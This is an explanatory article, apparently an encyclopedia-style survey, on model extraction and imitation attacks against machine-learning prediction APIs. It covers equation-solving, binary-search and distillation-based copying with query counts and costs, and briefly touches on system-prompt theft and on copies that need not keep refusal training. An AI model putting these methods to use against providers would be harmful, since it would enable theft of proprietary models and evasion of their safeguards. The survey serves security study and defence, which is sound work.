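# Model extraction and imitation attacks on machine learning APIs

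## What model extraction is and where it sits among attacks on AI systems

Model extraction means querying a machine learning model to obtain its parameters or to build another model that behaves like it. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes. A company that sells a model's predictions over the internet usually keeps these numbers on its own servers, and customers send inputs and get back answers. But each answer carries some information about the model, and a customer who gathers enough answers can train a copy on them. Researchers extracted models from commercial services in 2016, and developers of large language models reported extraction campaigns against their products in 2025 and 2026.

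The target model is the model behind the service, which papers also call the "victim", "oracle" or "teacher". The copy is the model the attacker obtains, also called the "surrogate", "substitute", "knockoff" or "student". Imitation is extraction in which the attacker trains a copy on the target's answers without recovering the target's parameters.

### What a prediction API returns

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another. A prediction API takes an input such as a photograph, runs the target model on it and returns the result. How much of the result it returns matters a great deal to someone trying to copy the model.

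Take a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and suppose the classes are dog, wolf and cat. For one photograph the network computes three raw scores, called logits: 5.0, 2.7 and 0.4. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. This list is the confidence vector. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of access, from least to most:

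- the hard label alone ("dog")
- the label with its probability ("dog, 0.90")
- the few most probable classes with their probabilities
- the whole confidence vector
- the logits

Unlike the hard label, the confidence vector shows that the target scores this dog as much closer to a wolf than to a cat. Logits contain a little more information, since adding the same constant to all three would change them but not the probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues expect attacks to work better as access grows, but returning fewer probabilities does not always make an attack much less effective. They trained copies of an image classifier with 1,000 classes, once on all its probabilities and once on only the five highest. In one such pair, the copy trained on all the probabilities had the right class among its top five predictions for 84.8% of test images, compared with 85.0% for the copy trained on only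 five.

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each step is a classification over the whole vocabulary, so a provider can expose probabilities here too. Some models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. A provider may show the trace, summarise it or withhold it. If the trace is visible, someone copying the model can train on the worked steps as well as the answer.

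### Distillation, with and without permission

To train a classifier, a developer feeds it examples and measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The developer then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process many times. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, −Σ yₖ log f(x)ₖ, where y is the desired output, f(x) is the model's output and the sum is over the classes k. In ordinary training, y comes from a human label, so for the dog photograph it is (1, 0, 0).

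Distillation replaces the human label with another model's output, here (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Developers often soften the vector first with a setting called temperature, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to sum to one. At T = 2 the example becomes roughly (0.70, 0.22, 0.07), which gives the copy a stronger signal about the wolf and the cat. With language models, the simplest form of distillation is to collect a larger model's replies to a set of prompts and train a smaller model to produce them.

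Distillation is a standard way to make a smaller, cheaper version of a model. Companies routinely do it with their own models, and a provider can also let customers do it as a product feature. When the owner has forbidden it, the same procedure is called adversarial distillation (companies also say "illicit distillation" or "distillation attack"). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, covered model theft in *LLM10*, an entry in an earlier edition of its list for language models. *LLM10* describes using one model to generate training data for another. It acknowledges that in the research that introduced the approach "model replication is not an attack", but warns that someone could use the approach against a proprietary model. Whether it is an attack depends on what the owner has permitted, and no single query reveals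 that, which is much of why extraction is hard to detect.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals that a copy can meet, and later work such as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) uses the same division.

- **Accuracy** is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on an input drawn from the real task.
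- **Fidelity** is the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong, on inputs from some chosen distribution.
- **Functional equivalence** means that the copy's output equals the target's output on every possible input.

Consider a spam filter and ten messages, five of them spam (S) and five legitimate (L). The target gets four wrong.

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
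|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | | |
| Target | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | S | S | 6/10 | |
| Copy A | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Copy B | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | S | S | 6/10 | 10/10 |

Copy A is the better product, but Copy B is more useful to a spammer because messages 4 and 5 get past both it and the target. Accuracy limits fidelity. If the target is right on a share *a* of inputs and the copy on a share *b*, they must disagree on at least |*a* − *b*| of them, so fidelity is at most 1 − |*a* − *b*|. A copy that is more accurate than its target therefore cannot have perfect fidelity.

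Copy B might still differ from the target on an eleventh message. Functional equivalence requires a copy to match the target on every input, including nonsense that no customer would send. A functionally equivalent copy can still have different parameters. In a network built from ReLU units (which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero), doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the output unchanged. Queries cannot distinguish these networks, so Jagielski and colleagues treat an exact copy of the weights as impossible and functional equivalence as the hardest goal that queries alone could reach.

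One theorem describes a family of networks, with two layers and 3*k* units per layer, that take on the order of *p*ᵏ queries to extract, where *p* is the number of values each input feature can take. For 8-bit pixels *p* is 256, so *k* = 10 already requires about 10²⁴ queries. Such a network can output zero everywhere except in one tiny region, which the attacker has to find by chance. This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and it does not show that networks trained in practice resist extraction. A second theorem from the same work shows that, given the weights of two networks, testing whether they are equivalent is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites this work as showing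 that extraction itself is NP-hard, but the theorem covers only the equivalence test.

A more practical limit applies to how closely a trained copy can match its target. In another experiment, on small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the target's training data and settings. The copies still matched the target on only 93.4% of test images. Agreement fell to 67.1% on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) and to 60.2% on random noise. Each training run produces a slightly different model because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random, but fixing both raised agreement on test images only to 93.7%. Imitation therefore suits an attacker who wants accuracy, or fair fidelity on ordinary inputs, but one who wants equivalence has to compute the weights by other means.

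### What an attacker knows and can vary

Some attackers know the target's architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers). Extraction does not always require this knowledge, although *Beyond Slow Signs* cites earlier work in which it raised fidelity. Many deployed models start from a public model, which reveals part of their design.

Data matters more in most attacks. The attacker needs inputs to send, preferably ones similar to those in the real task. Jagielski and colleagues assume the attacker can collect unlabelled inputs, which is reasonable, since someone who wants to use the copy presumably has inputs that need answers. In their largest test, the attacker used 1.3 million public images, while the target's owner had trained it on a billion labelled ones.

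Another variable is the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can afford or is allowed. It depends on prices, rate limits and the number of accounts the attacker controls. A large stock of unlabelled data can replace some queries, because some training methods learn from inputs that the attacker never sends to the target. The last variable, the type of output, is the one the provider controls most directly. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, rates the difficulty of the attack as low to moderate.

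### Attacks that are easy to confuse with it

An intruder who breaks into a company's servers and downloads the weights gets an exact copy of the model. The defences are those of ordinary computer security, such as access control and encryption, so OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* lists a direct leak of the model as a separate threat. OWASP's *Input threats*, however, uses "model exfiltration" for copying a model by harvesting its answers, although the phrase suggests stolen files. Side-channel attacks fall between stealing files and harvesting answers. The attacker measures the power use or electromagnetic emissions of the chip that runs the model and infers the weights. NIST counts this as extraction even though it requires more than access to the API.

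Other attacks use the same API to obtain different information. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a model to reproduce text it has memorised. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports experiments from August and September 2025 and concludes that copyrighted text remains recoverable from commercial models despite their safeguards, although GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and eventually refused to continue. Membership inference is an attempt to determine only whether a given record was in the training set. Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer what its training data looked like. MITRE's *Invert AI Model* describes it as reconstructing training data from confidence scores, whereas Vassilev and colleagues write that, for classifiers, it yields images that resemble the training examples but cannot directly reconstruct them.

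Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a model's output can reveal about any single training record. It protects against membership inference and data reconstruction, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that it offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it is designed to protect the training data, not the model.

Prompt theft targets the system prompt, the hidden instructions that many applications put in front of whatever the user types. A well-made prompt can be a trade secret. Unlike model extraction, prompt theft gives the attacker only the instructions, and the attacker still needs someone's model to run them on. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

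### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify it

Three bodies maintain the lists that security teams consult most often, and they draw the category differently.

NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, alongside membership inference and data reconstruction. A footnote explains that the privacy loss here is the owner's loss of confidential information about the model. The glossary defines extraction as an attack that obtains details of the model's architecture or parameters. A strict reading of this definition excludes imitation, because someone who trains a copy on the target's answers may never learn any of its weights. The body of the document is broader and lists training a copy as one extraction technique, along with calculating the weights directly and using side channels. The chapter on generative models also describes extraction in terms of architecture and parameters.

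MITRE, a US non-profit that runs government research centres, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. Its entry *Extract AI Model* describes an imitation attack, in which an adversary queries a model repeatedly, collects the outputs into a dataset and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline. A campaign that trains a rival chatbot on a language model's replies therefore matches this definition exactly, though it fits the one in NIST's glossary poorly. The parent entry, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, groups model extraction with model inversion and membership inference as ways of getting private information out through the API.

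OWASP has changed its classification the most. Its earlier list gave model theft its own entry, which covered break-ins, leaks by employees, side channels and copying through the API. The 2025 edition drops that entry and lists extraction through the API and "functional model replication" as two of the seven examples in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, beside floods of requests and attacks that run up the provider's bill. OWASP groups them because they all depend on an application that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled queries. This reasoning suits a crude attack from one account, and it supports the remedies OWASP lists, such as rate limits and less exposure of token probabilities. It applies less well to a customer who copies the model while staying within the quota and paying every invoice, because the harm then comes from how the customer uses the answers, not from excessive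 consumption.

Unbounded Consumption then rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition. This is weak evidence of growing concern about copying. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the entry rose because OWASP refocused it on attackers' ability to trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves.

### Why it counts as a security problem

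The most obvious reason is money. A developer pays for the data, the final training run, and the trial and error needed to find a good design, which Jagielski and colleagues note often costs more than the final run. A copier avoids most of these costs. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* adds that the owner loses sales, because anyone with a copy can use the service without limit and without paying. The size of the loss depends on the copy's accuracy, and a poor copy may cost the owner very little.

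Extraction also helps attackers prepare other attacks. An attacker who wants to fool a model but has only API access must probe it with queries that the owner can monitor. A copy lets the attacker inspect every parameter and search for inputs that cause mistakes, then try those inputs on the original. RAND compares such copies to training ranges. Fidelity to the original matters most here, because a mistake that only the copy makes is useless to the attacker. Extraction is less useful for this purpose when a similar model is already public, because the attacker can practise on that one instead.

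The owner's rate limits, access controls and detection systems also do not apply to a copy on somebody else's machine, because they run on the owner's servers. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, but someone who copies a model does not have to repeat that training. How much of the refusal behaviour carries over depends largely on which answers the copier collects.

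## Recovering simple classifiers exactly, 2005 to 2016

Researchers first extracted linear classifiers, which are simple enough that an attacker can compute their parameters instead of training an imitation. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In many spam filters, for example, each word raises or lowers a message's score, and the filter blocks the message if the score is above the threshold. Inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary.

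### What a spammer gains from the boundary

A spammer wants to get a message past the filter with the least damage to the sales pitch. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, expressed this damage as a cost function, which is lowest for the spammer's ideal advertisement and higher for any altered version. Removing the product's name, for example, probably raises the cost more than removing most other words. The best message is the one with the lowest cost that the filter lets through, and it is much easier to find if the spammer knows the filter's weights.

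A spammer can learn about a filter by sending test messages to an account behind it and seeing which ones arrive. Learning theorists call this a membership query, in which the learner picks an example and asks whether it belongs to an unknown concept. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied what a learner can work out from membership queries and several other types. Lowd and Meek also used membership queries but set an easier goal, because a spammer can leave most of the filter's decision boundary unexplored and still find a message that passes and is close to the one they want to send.

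### Recovering weights from yes/no answers

When every feature can take any numerical value, Lowd and Meek's method starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes.

1. Change the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the passing one. At some point the answer flips, and the feature changed last must have a non-zero weight. With *n* features this takes at most *n* queries.
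2. Set the size of that weight to 1. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision, so the attacker can choose the scale.
3. Adjust this feature by binary search, testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time, until the message is almost on the boundary. Then move it one unit back into the passing side, so that its score is about 1 below the threshold.
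4. From that point, move each other feature on its own until the answer flips. If this takes *t* units, the size of the weight is 1/*t*, and the direction of the move gives its sign. A feature that flips the answer after half a unit has twice the weight of the first feature, and one that takes four units has a quarter of it.

Each query in a binary search halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold and twenty about a millionfold. The number of queries needed to find each weight therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and the attacker repeats the search once per feature.

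Attackers can extract a model with fewer queries if they choose the inputs than if they rely on random labelled examples. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares the two approaches. To learn a linear classifier with *d* features to within an error of ε, a passive learner needs roughly *d*/ε examples, while a learner who chooses the queries needs roughly *d* log(1/ε), under some assumptions about the data. With one feature and an error of 0.001, that is on the order of a thousand examples against ten queries. An attacker can also invent inputs instead of picking them from a collection, which *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) treats as the stronger position for a learner. An API processes invented inputs even when a human labeller might find them meaningless.

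Real spam filters are harder to recover because their features are mostly words that are either present or absent, so an attacker can't vary them gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that, with such features, even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's answer is NP-complete. They therefore looked only for a message that passes the filter with few changes to the attacker's original spam. Their second algorithm starts from a message that passes and repeatedly undoes any change that isn't needed to pass, or replaces two changes with one. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

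To test it, they trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled: naive Bayes, which was then very popular, and maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. With a dictionary of 23,000 words to choose from, the attacker needed a median of 261,000 queries and 23 word changes against naive Bayes, and 119,000 queries and 10 changes against maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000 and raised the changes only to 34 and 12. More than half of the resulting messages were within 17% of the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a starting pair of messages, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

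The experiment therefore demonstrated evasion, while exact recovery had only been proved mathematically, for continuous features. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that evasion can take far fewer queries than recovery. They studied classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, with no dents or holes. Recovering such a boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but their algorithms need only polynomially many to find an input that evades the classifier with close to the smallest possible change. Even for linear classifiers, one of the algorithms uses fewer queries than recovering the weights first.

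A spammer with many messages to send would prefer a reusable list of words typical of legitimate email. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much test queries improve such a list. Without queries, an attacker had to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter. About 3,100 queries cut this to 59 words, and 62,000 queries cut it to 29. For a maximum entropy filter, the number fell from 149 words to 20 with about 4,300 queries, and to 9 with 69,000. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through.

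They doubted that giving random wrong answers would help, because an attacker can repeat a test and average the results. Frequent retraining worked much better. One attack cut the amount of spam that the maximum entropy filter blocked by 99.8%, but after the filter was retrained on attacked messages, it blocked about as much as before. Retraining works against this attack because a word list becomes less useful when the filter changes. It would do less against someone who copied a model to use it, since an old copy still gives useful predictions.

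### Solving for a logistic regression

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller BigML ran services that trained a model on a customer's data and answered queries to it over the internet. All four returned probabilities along with the label. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that, with these probabilities, extracting a model could require only school algebra.

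A logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. With weights *w* and a constant *b*, it computes the score *w·x + b* and returns

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·x + b*)).

The attacker can reverse this last step, because ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w·x + b*. The left side, called the logit, can be calculated from the answer, and the attacker chose *x*, so only *w* and *b* are unknown. The equation is linear in both. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to find them, provided that none of the resulting equations follows from the others.

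For example, a model with two features might have *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know *w* or *b* sends three queries.

| Query | Probability returned | Logit | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −1. Unlike in a binary search, no query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

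On the binary models that Tramèr and colleagues trained, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every tested input, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set, so a customer could pay to train a model on millions of records and then extract it with a few dozen predictions.

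With *c* classes there are *c*(*d* + 1) unknowns, and the equations are no longer linear. The attacker guesses values for the unknowns and adjusts them until the copy's probabilities match the target's, much as in ordinary training. For multiclass logistic regression, this method produced copies that agreed with the target on every tested input, using 260 queries on average.

Small neural networks took more queries to copy. For one network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised agreement to 99.96%. This was very close imitation, not exact recovery, because the search can settle on parameters that fit the answers well but differ from the target's. Methods that compute a network's weights exactly came later.

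### Following the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree tests one feature after another and ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so an attacker has no smooth formula to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the score to identify the leaf. If only one leaf returns "good risk" with a confidence of 0.87314, an attacker who sees that answer twice knows that both inputs followed the same path.

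Their example is a tree with two features, size (from 0 to 100) and colour. The attacker queries size 50 and colour red, and the answer identifies leaf 2. Keeping the colour red, the attacker tries sizes 0 and 100 and reaches leaves 1 and 5, so the tree must split on size somewhere in between. Binary search finds the splits at 40 and 60, so leaf 2 requires a size above 40 and at most 60. The attacker then returns to size 50 and tries the other colours, none of which leads to leaf 2. The attacker repeats the procedure from each new leaf until no new leaves turn up.

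BigML's service made this easier by accepting inputs with missing features. If the tree needed a missing feature, the service answered from the node it had reached. An attacker could therefore start with an empty input, fill in one feature at a time to see which changed the answer, and uncover the tree layer by layer from the top. For a tree trained on US tax records, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. The layered method also helped when several leaves returned the same label and score. A tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The first method matched it on 92.5% of test inputs and the layered method on all of them. The layered method matched each of eight public trees on at least 99.7% of test inputs.

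### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues then ran the attacks over the internet against models they had trained in their own accounts. By default, Amazon's service sorted each numerical feature into bins before applying the logistic regression, so the attackers first had to find the edges of the bins by searching for values at which the answer changed. This is why the smallest model in the table, which had only two features, took 278 queries.

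| Service | Target model | Data | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Circles (synthetic) | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Iris | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (income) | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit (loan risk) | 1,150 | 631 s | Set by the model's owner |
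| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 s | Set by the model's owner |

All six copies matched their targets on every tested input. Most of the attack time was spent waiting for answers, which took about a tenth of a second each from Amazon and half a second from BigML. The models were small even by 2016 standards, but they were of the kinds that the two services offered.

### Withholding the probabilities

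The obvious defense is to return only the hard label, which puts the attacker back in the setting Lowd and Meek studied. Tramèr and colleagues tried the line-search method on their binary logistic regressions, and it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations.

They also tested an approach that needs fewer queries but gives up exact recovery. In adaptive retraining, the attacker labels some random inputs with the API and trains a first copy on them. The attacker then picks new inputs close to the copy's decision boundary, where its predictions are least certain, labels them with the API and retrains the copy. After 827 queries on average, the copy's predictions matched the target's on more than 99% of tested inputs.

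For multiclass logistic regression, reaching agreement above 99.9% took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most, about 100 times as many as when the API returned probabilities. For small neural networks, choosing inputs near the decision boundary helped little, and 108,200 queries gave 99.2% agreement on test data. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a network this way would be cheaper than paying for its predictions. They did not test decision trees with labels alone.

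Withholding probabilities therefore multiplies the attacker's costs, but those costs start very low. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 65,000 queries cost $6.50. Better algorithms have also reduced the number of queries needed. Using labels alone, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted most of their linear classifiers with about $0.09 worth of Amazon queries, and randomly changing some of the answers raised the bill only to $3.65. Withholding probabilities also hurts the honest customers who need them.

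### Rounding the probabilities

A less restrictive option is to return probabilities with fewer digits. In the two-feature example, rounding to one decimal turns the three answers into 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. Their logits are 0.405, 2.197 and −0.405, and the same subtraction gives the parameters in the last row.

| Answers | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two decimals (0.62, 0.92, 0.38) | 1.95 | −0.98 | 0.49 |
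| One decimal (0.6, 0.9, 0.4) | 1.79 | −0.81 | 0.41 |

Rounding to one decimal puts *w*₁ off by 10% and the other two parameters off by 19%, but it changes few labels. If both features are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the one-decimal copy disagrees with the target on only about 1.5% of inputs, and the two-decimal copy on about 0.04%. The disagreement is small because all three parameters shrink by broadly similar proportions, and shrinking them equally would not move the boundary. Rounding does more damage to probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, 0.97 becomes 1.0, whose logit is infinite, so that answer gives no usable equation.

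Tests on larger models gave similar results. For multiclass logistic regression, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than retraining from labels alone. Results for decision trees varied more, because rounding makes some leaves indistinguishable. The attack kept working on two of the classification trees until scores were rounded to two decimals, but rounding to three or four seriously undermined it on the others. Trees that predict a number were unaffected, since the prediction itself identifies the leaf. Later defences deliberately altered the probabilities rather than only rounding them.

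Tramèr and colleagues also suggested selling predictions from ensembles, which combine the answers of many models, but they did not test whether ensembles are harder to extract.

### The end of an assumption

Services that sold a model's predictions relied on what Tramèr and colleagues called "an inherent assumption of secrecy" about the model itself. Owners who charged per prediction depended on this assumption, as did providers that recovered the cost of training through later fees. Tramèr and colleagues showed with their attacks that the assumption failed for every API they investigated.

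It failed for training data too. Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, keeps some of its training examples among its parameters, and solving for the parameters of one such model produced recognisable images of the handwritten digits it had been trained on. Another test targeted a face recogniser for 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying it directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Extracting a close copy took 41,216, and the attacker could then reconstruct the faces from the copy without further queries.

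BigML's blog post *Hype or Reality?* (2016), by atakancetinsoy, called many of the results obvious, since any available model can label data for training another. It pointed out that no BigML customer was charging for predictions, and that customers could already download their own models. It said owners who did charge could make copying prohibitively expensive by raising the price per prediction, and that BigML could easily detect and slow the systematic searches needed to copy a complex model. BigML also expected intellectual property law to deter copying, as it does for other software.

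Raising the price per prediction would deter only attackers for whom the copy has a fixed value, such as a fraudster who stands to gain a certain amount by evading a detector. If extraction takes 1,150 queries, it still saves money for any customer who wants more than 1,150 predictions, because a higher price raises the cost of honest use in the same proportion. Detecting systematic searches is more promising against the attacks on trees, which send long runs of related queries, than against attacks that send a single batch of a few dozen random inputs.

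In August 2026 the USENIX Security Symposium, where the 2016 paper first appeared, gave it a Test of Time Award. Co-author Thomas Ristenpart connects the paper's findings to the design of today's chatbot interfaces in the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*, and describes hardening them against extraction as an ongoing challenge.

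## Copying image classifiers by training on their answers, 2017 to 2021

The equation-solving attacks of 2016 did not carry over to deep neural networks, the many-layered models that had become standard for image recognition. Tramèr and colleagues had used about five queries per parameter to copy a network with 2,225 parameters almost perfectly. ResNet-34, a common image classifier of the time, has about 21 million parameters, so the same ratio would require more than 100 million queries. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) point out in *MAZE* that the method also required partial knowledge of the network's design, such as how many units it had and how they were connected. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the 2016 approach on larger image classifiers, and their copies did no better than guessing.

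Researchers turned instead to imitation, training a copy on the target's answers to inputs they chose. The copy can have a different architecture from the target if it is large enough for the task. Orekondy and colleagues tested targets with two different architectures, and larger copies generally did better for both. Finding suitable inputs is harder than choosing an architecture, because the attacker doesn't have the target's training images.

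### Enlarging a small set of examples

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted to fool a classifier, not to compete with it. They therefore needed a copy whose decision boundaries resembled the target's, even if it was not very accurate. They assumed an attacker with a handful of images and an API that returned only hard labels. Sending random noise failed, probably because noise is so unlike real inputs. Their method instead grew the handful of images into thousands:

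1. Label the first images with the API and train a copy on them.
2. For each image, calculate whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the copy's score for the label that the target gave.
3. Shift every pixel by a small fixed step, up or down according to that result, and add the new image to the set.
4. Label the new images with the API, retrain the copy and repeat.

The new image is *x*′ = *x* + λ · sign(∂*C*ᵧ(*x*)/∂*x*), where *C*ᵧ is the copy's score for the target's label *y* and λ is the step size. The reasoning is that the copy needs the most examples in the directions where its output changes fastest, because those examples help it locate the boundaries between classes.

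The set doubles in each round, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, a service that had trained a classifier on handwritten digits they uploaded. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. Starting from 150 digits that the classifier had not seen in training, the copy reached 81.20%. Starting from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad, it reached 67.00%. Both copies were less accurate than the original, but adversarial examples built with them fooled MetaMind's classifier 84.24% and 78.72% of the time, respectively. In another test, on traffic signs, a copy with 60.12% accuracy produced adversarial examples at least as effective as those from copies with 71.42% accuracy.

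The method was much less useful for producing a working classifier. When Kariyappa and colleagues tested it on harder tasks, the copy reached only 13% of the target's accuracy on traffic signs and 18% on photographs of house numbers. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, attributes such low accuracy to the fact that the method aims to approximate decision boundaries.

### Sending unrelated photographs

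An attacker with few relevant images can download millions of irrelevant ones and use those to copy a classifier. In *Copycat CNN* (2018), Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues sent 3.4 million public photographs to three classifiers they had trained themselves. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is widely used for images.) The classifiers recognised facial expressions, nine kinds of object, and pedestrian crossings in satellite pictures. A classifier has to put every input into one of its classes, so the expression classifier would assign an expression even to a picture of a teapot. The copies were trained on these labels alone, and they came within 6 percentage points of the original classifier on expressions and within 1.3 points on the other two tasks.

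The photographs used to copy the object classifier were somewhat related to its task, because most came from ImageNet, a public collection with many animals and vehicles. The copy of the expression classifier started from a network that others had already trained to recognise faces.

Correia-Silva and colleagues then copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API. Labelling the 3.4 million photographs took almost four days and cost $342, and the resulting copy scored 34.1% on their test against the API's 35.1%. A second copy, trained on 65,660 face images that were more relevant to the task, scored 35.4% and cost $6.57, about a fiftieth as much. The API did badly on this test, so the experiment is weak evidence about copying a good classifier.

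The targets in *Copycat CNN* had at most nine classes. Orekondy and colleagues copied classifiers with up to 256 classes, using 60,000 queries and the full confidence vectors. One target distinguished 200 bird species, only about 1% of which are ImageNet categories. A copy trained on the target's answers to random ImageNet photographs still identified 68.0% of the test birds correctly, compared with the target's 76.5%. Replacing ImageNet with another large public collection made little difference.

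A plausible explanation is that the copy, which started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, could already detect colours, textures and shapes, and had to learn only which species the bird classifier associates with them. Even a photograph of a lizard reveals some of these associations, because the classifier's 200 probabilities show which species it associates with green scales or a striped back.

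Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial API that describes faces, spending $30 on queries. They used two public collections of face images, because the API returns nothing when it finds no face and random photographs would have wasted money. The copies performed 76% to 82% as well as the API.

### Choosing which images to send

If queries cost money, the attacker should send the most informative ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues linked this choice of queries to active learning, in which a learning algorithm chooses the examples that a human should label. In extraction the target model labels the examples, so choosing them well saves queries instead of human work.

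Orekondy and colleagues built a selection method that learns as it goes. It sorts the attacker's images into categories, draws a category at random and sends some of its images to the target. If the answers score better than the recent average, the method draws that category more often, and if they score worse, less often. The score can reward three things:

- confident answers from the target, which suggest that the images are relevant to its task
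- variety in the classes it predicts
- disagreement between the target and the copy

Active learning often favours examples the model is uncertain about. That worked badly here, because when the target model is uncertain about a random photograph, the photograph is usually irrelevant to its task.

The method helped most when the pool contained the target's own training images among 2.2 million others. The bird copy then needed 10,000 queries to match the accuracy that random selection reached with 60,000. With only outside images to choose from, the gains were mostly small. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.7% for birds, but with ImageNet images it fell from 47.7% to 44.6% for a classifier that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina. That target gave confident answers about every image, so the method had no useful signal to follow.

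### Generating images without any data

In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), Truong, Walls and colleagues measured how much a copy's accuracy depends on the images used to query the target. Their target was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Queries from CIFAR-100, a similar collection from the same source, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Copies made with photographs of house numbers reached at most 66.6%, and those made with handwritten digits at most 37.2%. The difficulty of the task also mattered, since even random noise was enough to copy a house-number classifier to more than 84% accuracy.

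Truong and colleagues and Kariyappa and colleagues, working at the same time, removed the need for images altogether. Both trained a second network, called a generator, to turn random numbers into queries. The attacker sends each generated image to the target and the copy and measures how much their answers differ. Training adjusts the copy to reduce this difference and the generator to increase it:

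min over *C*, max over *G*, of the average of *D*(*T*(*G*(*z*)), *C*(*G*(*z*))),

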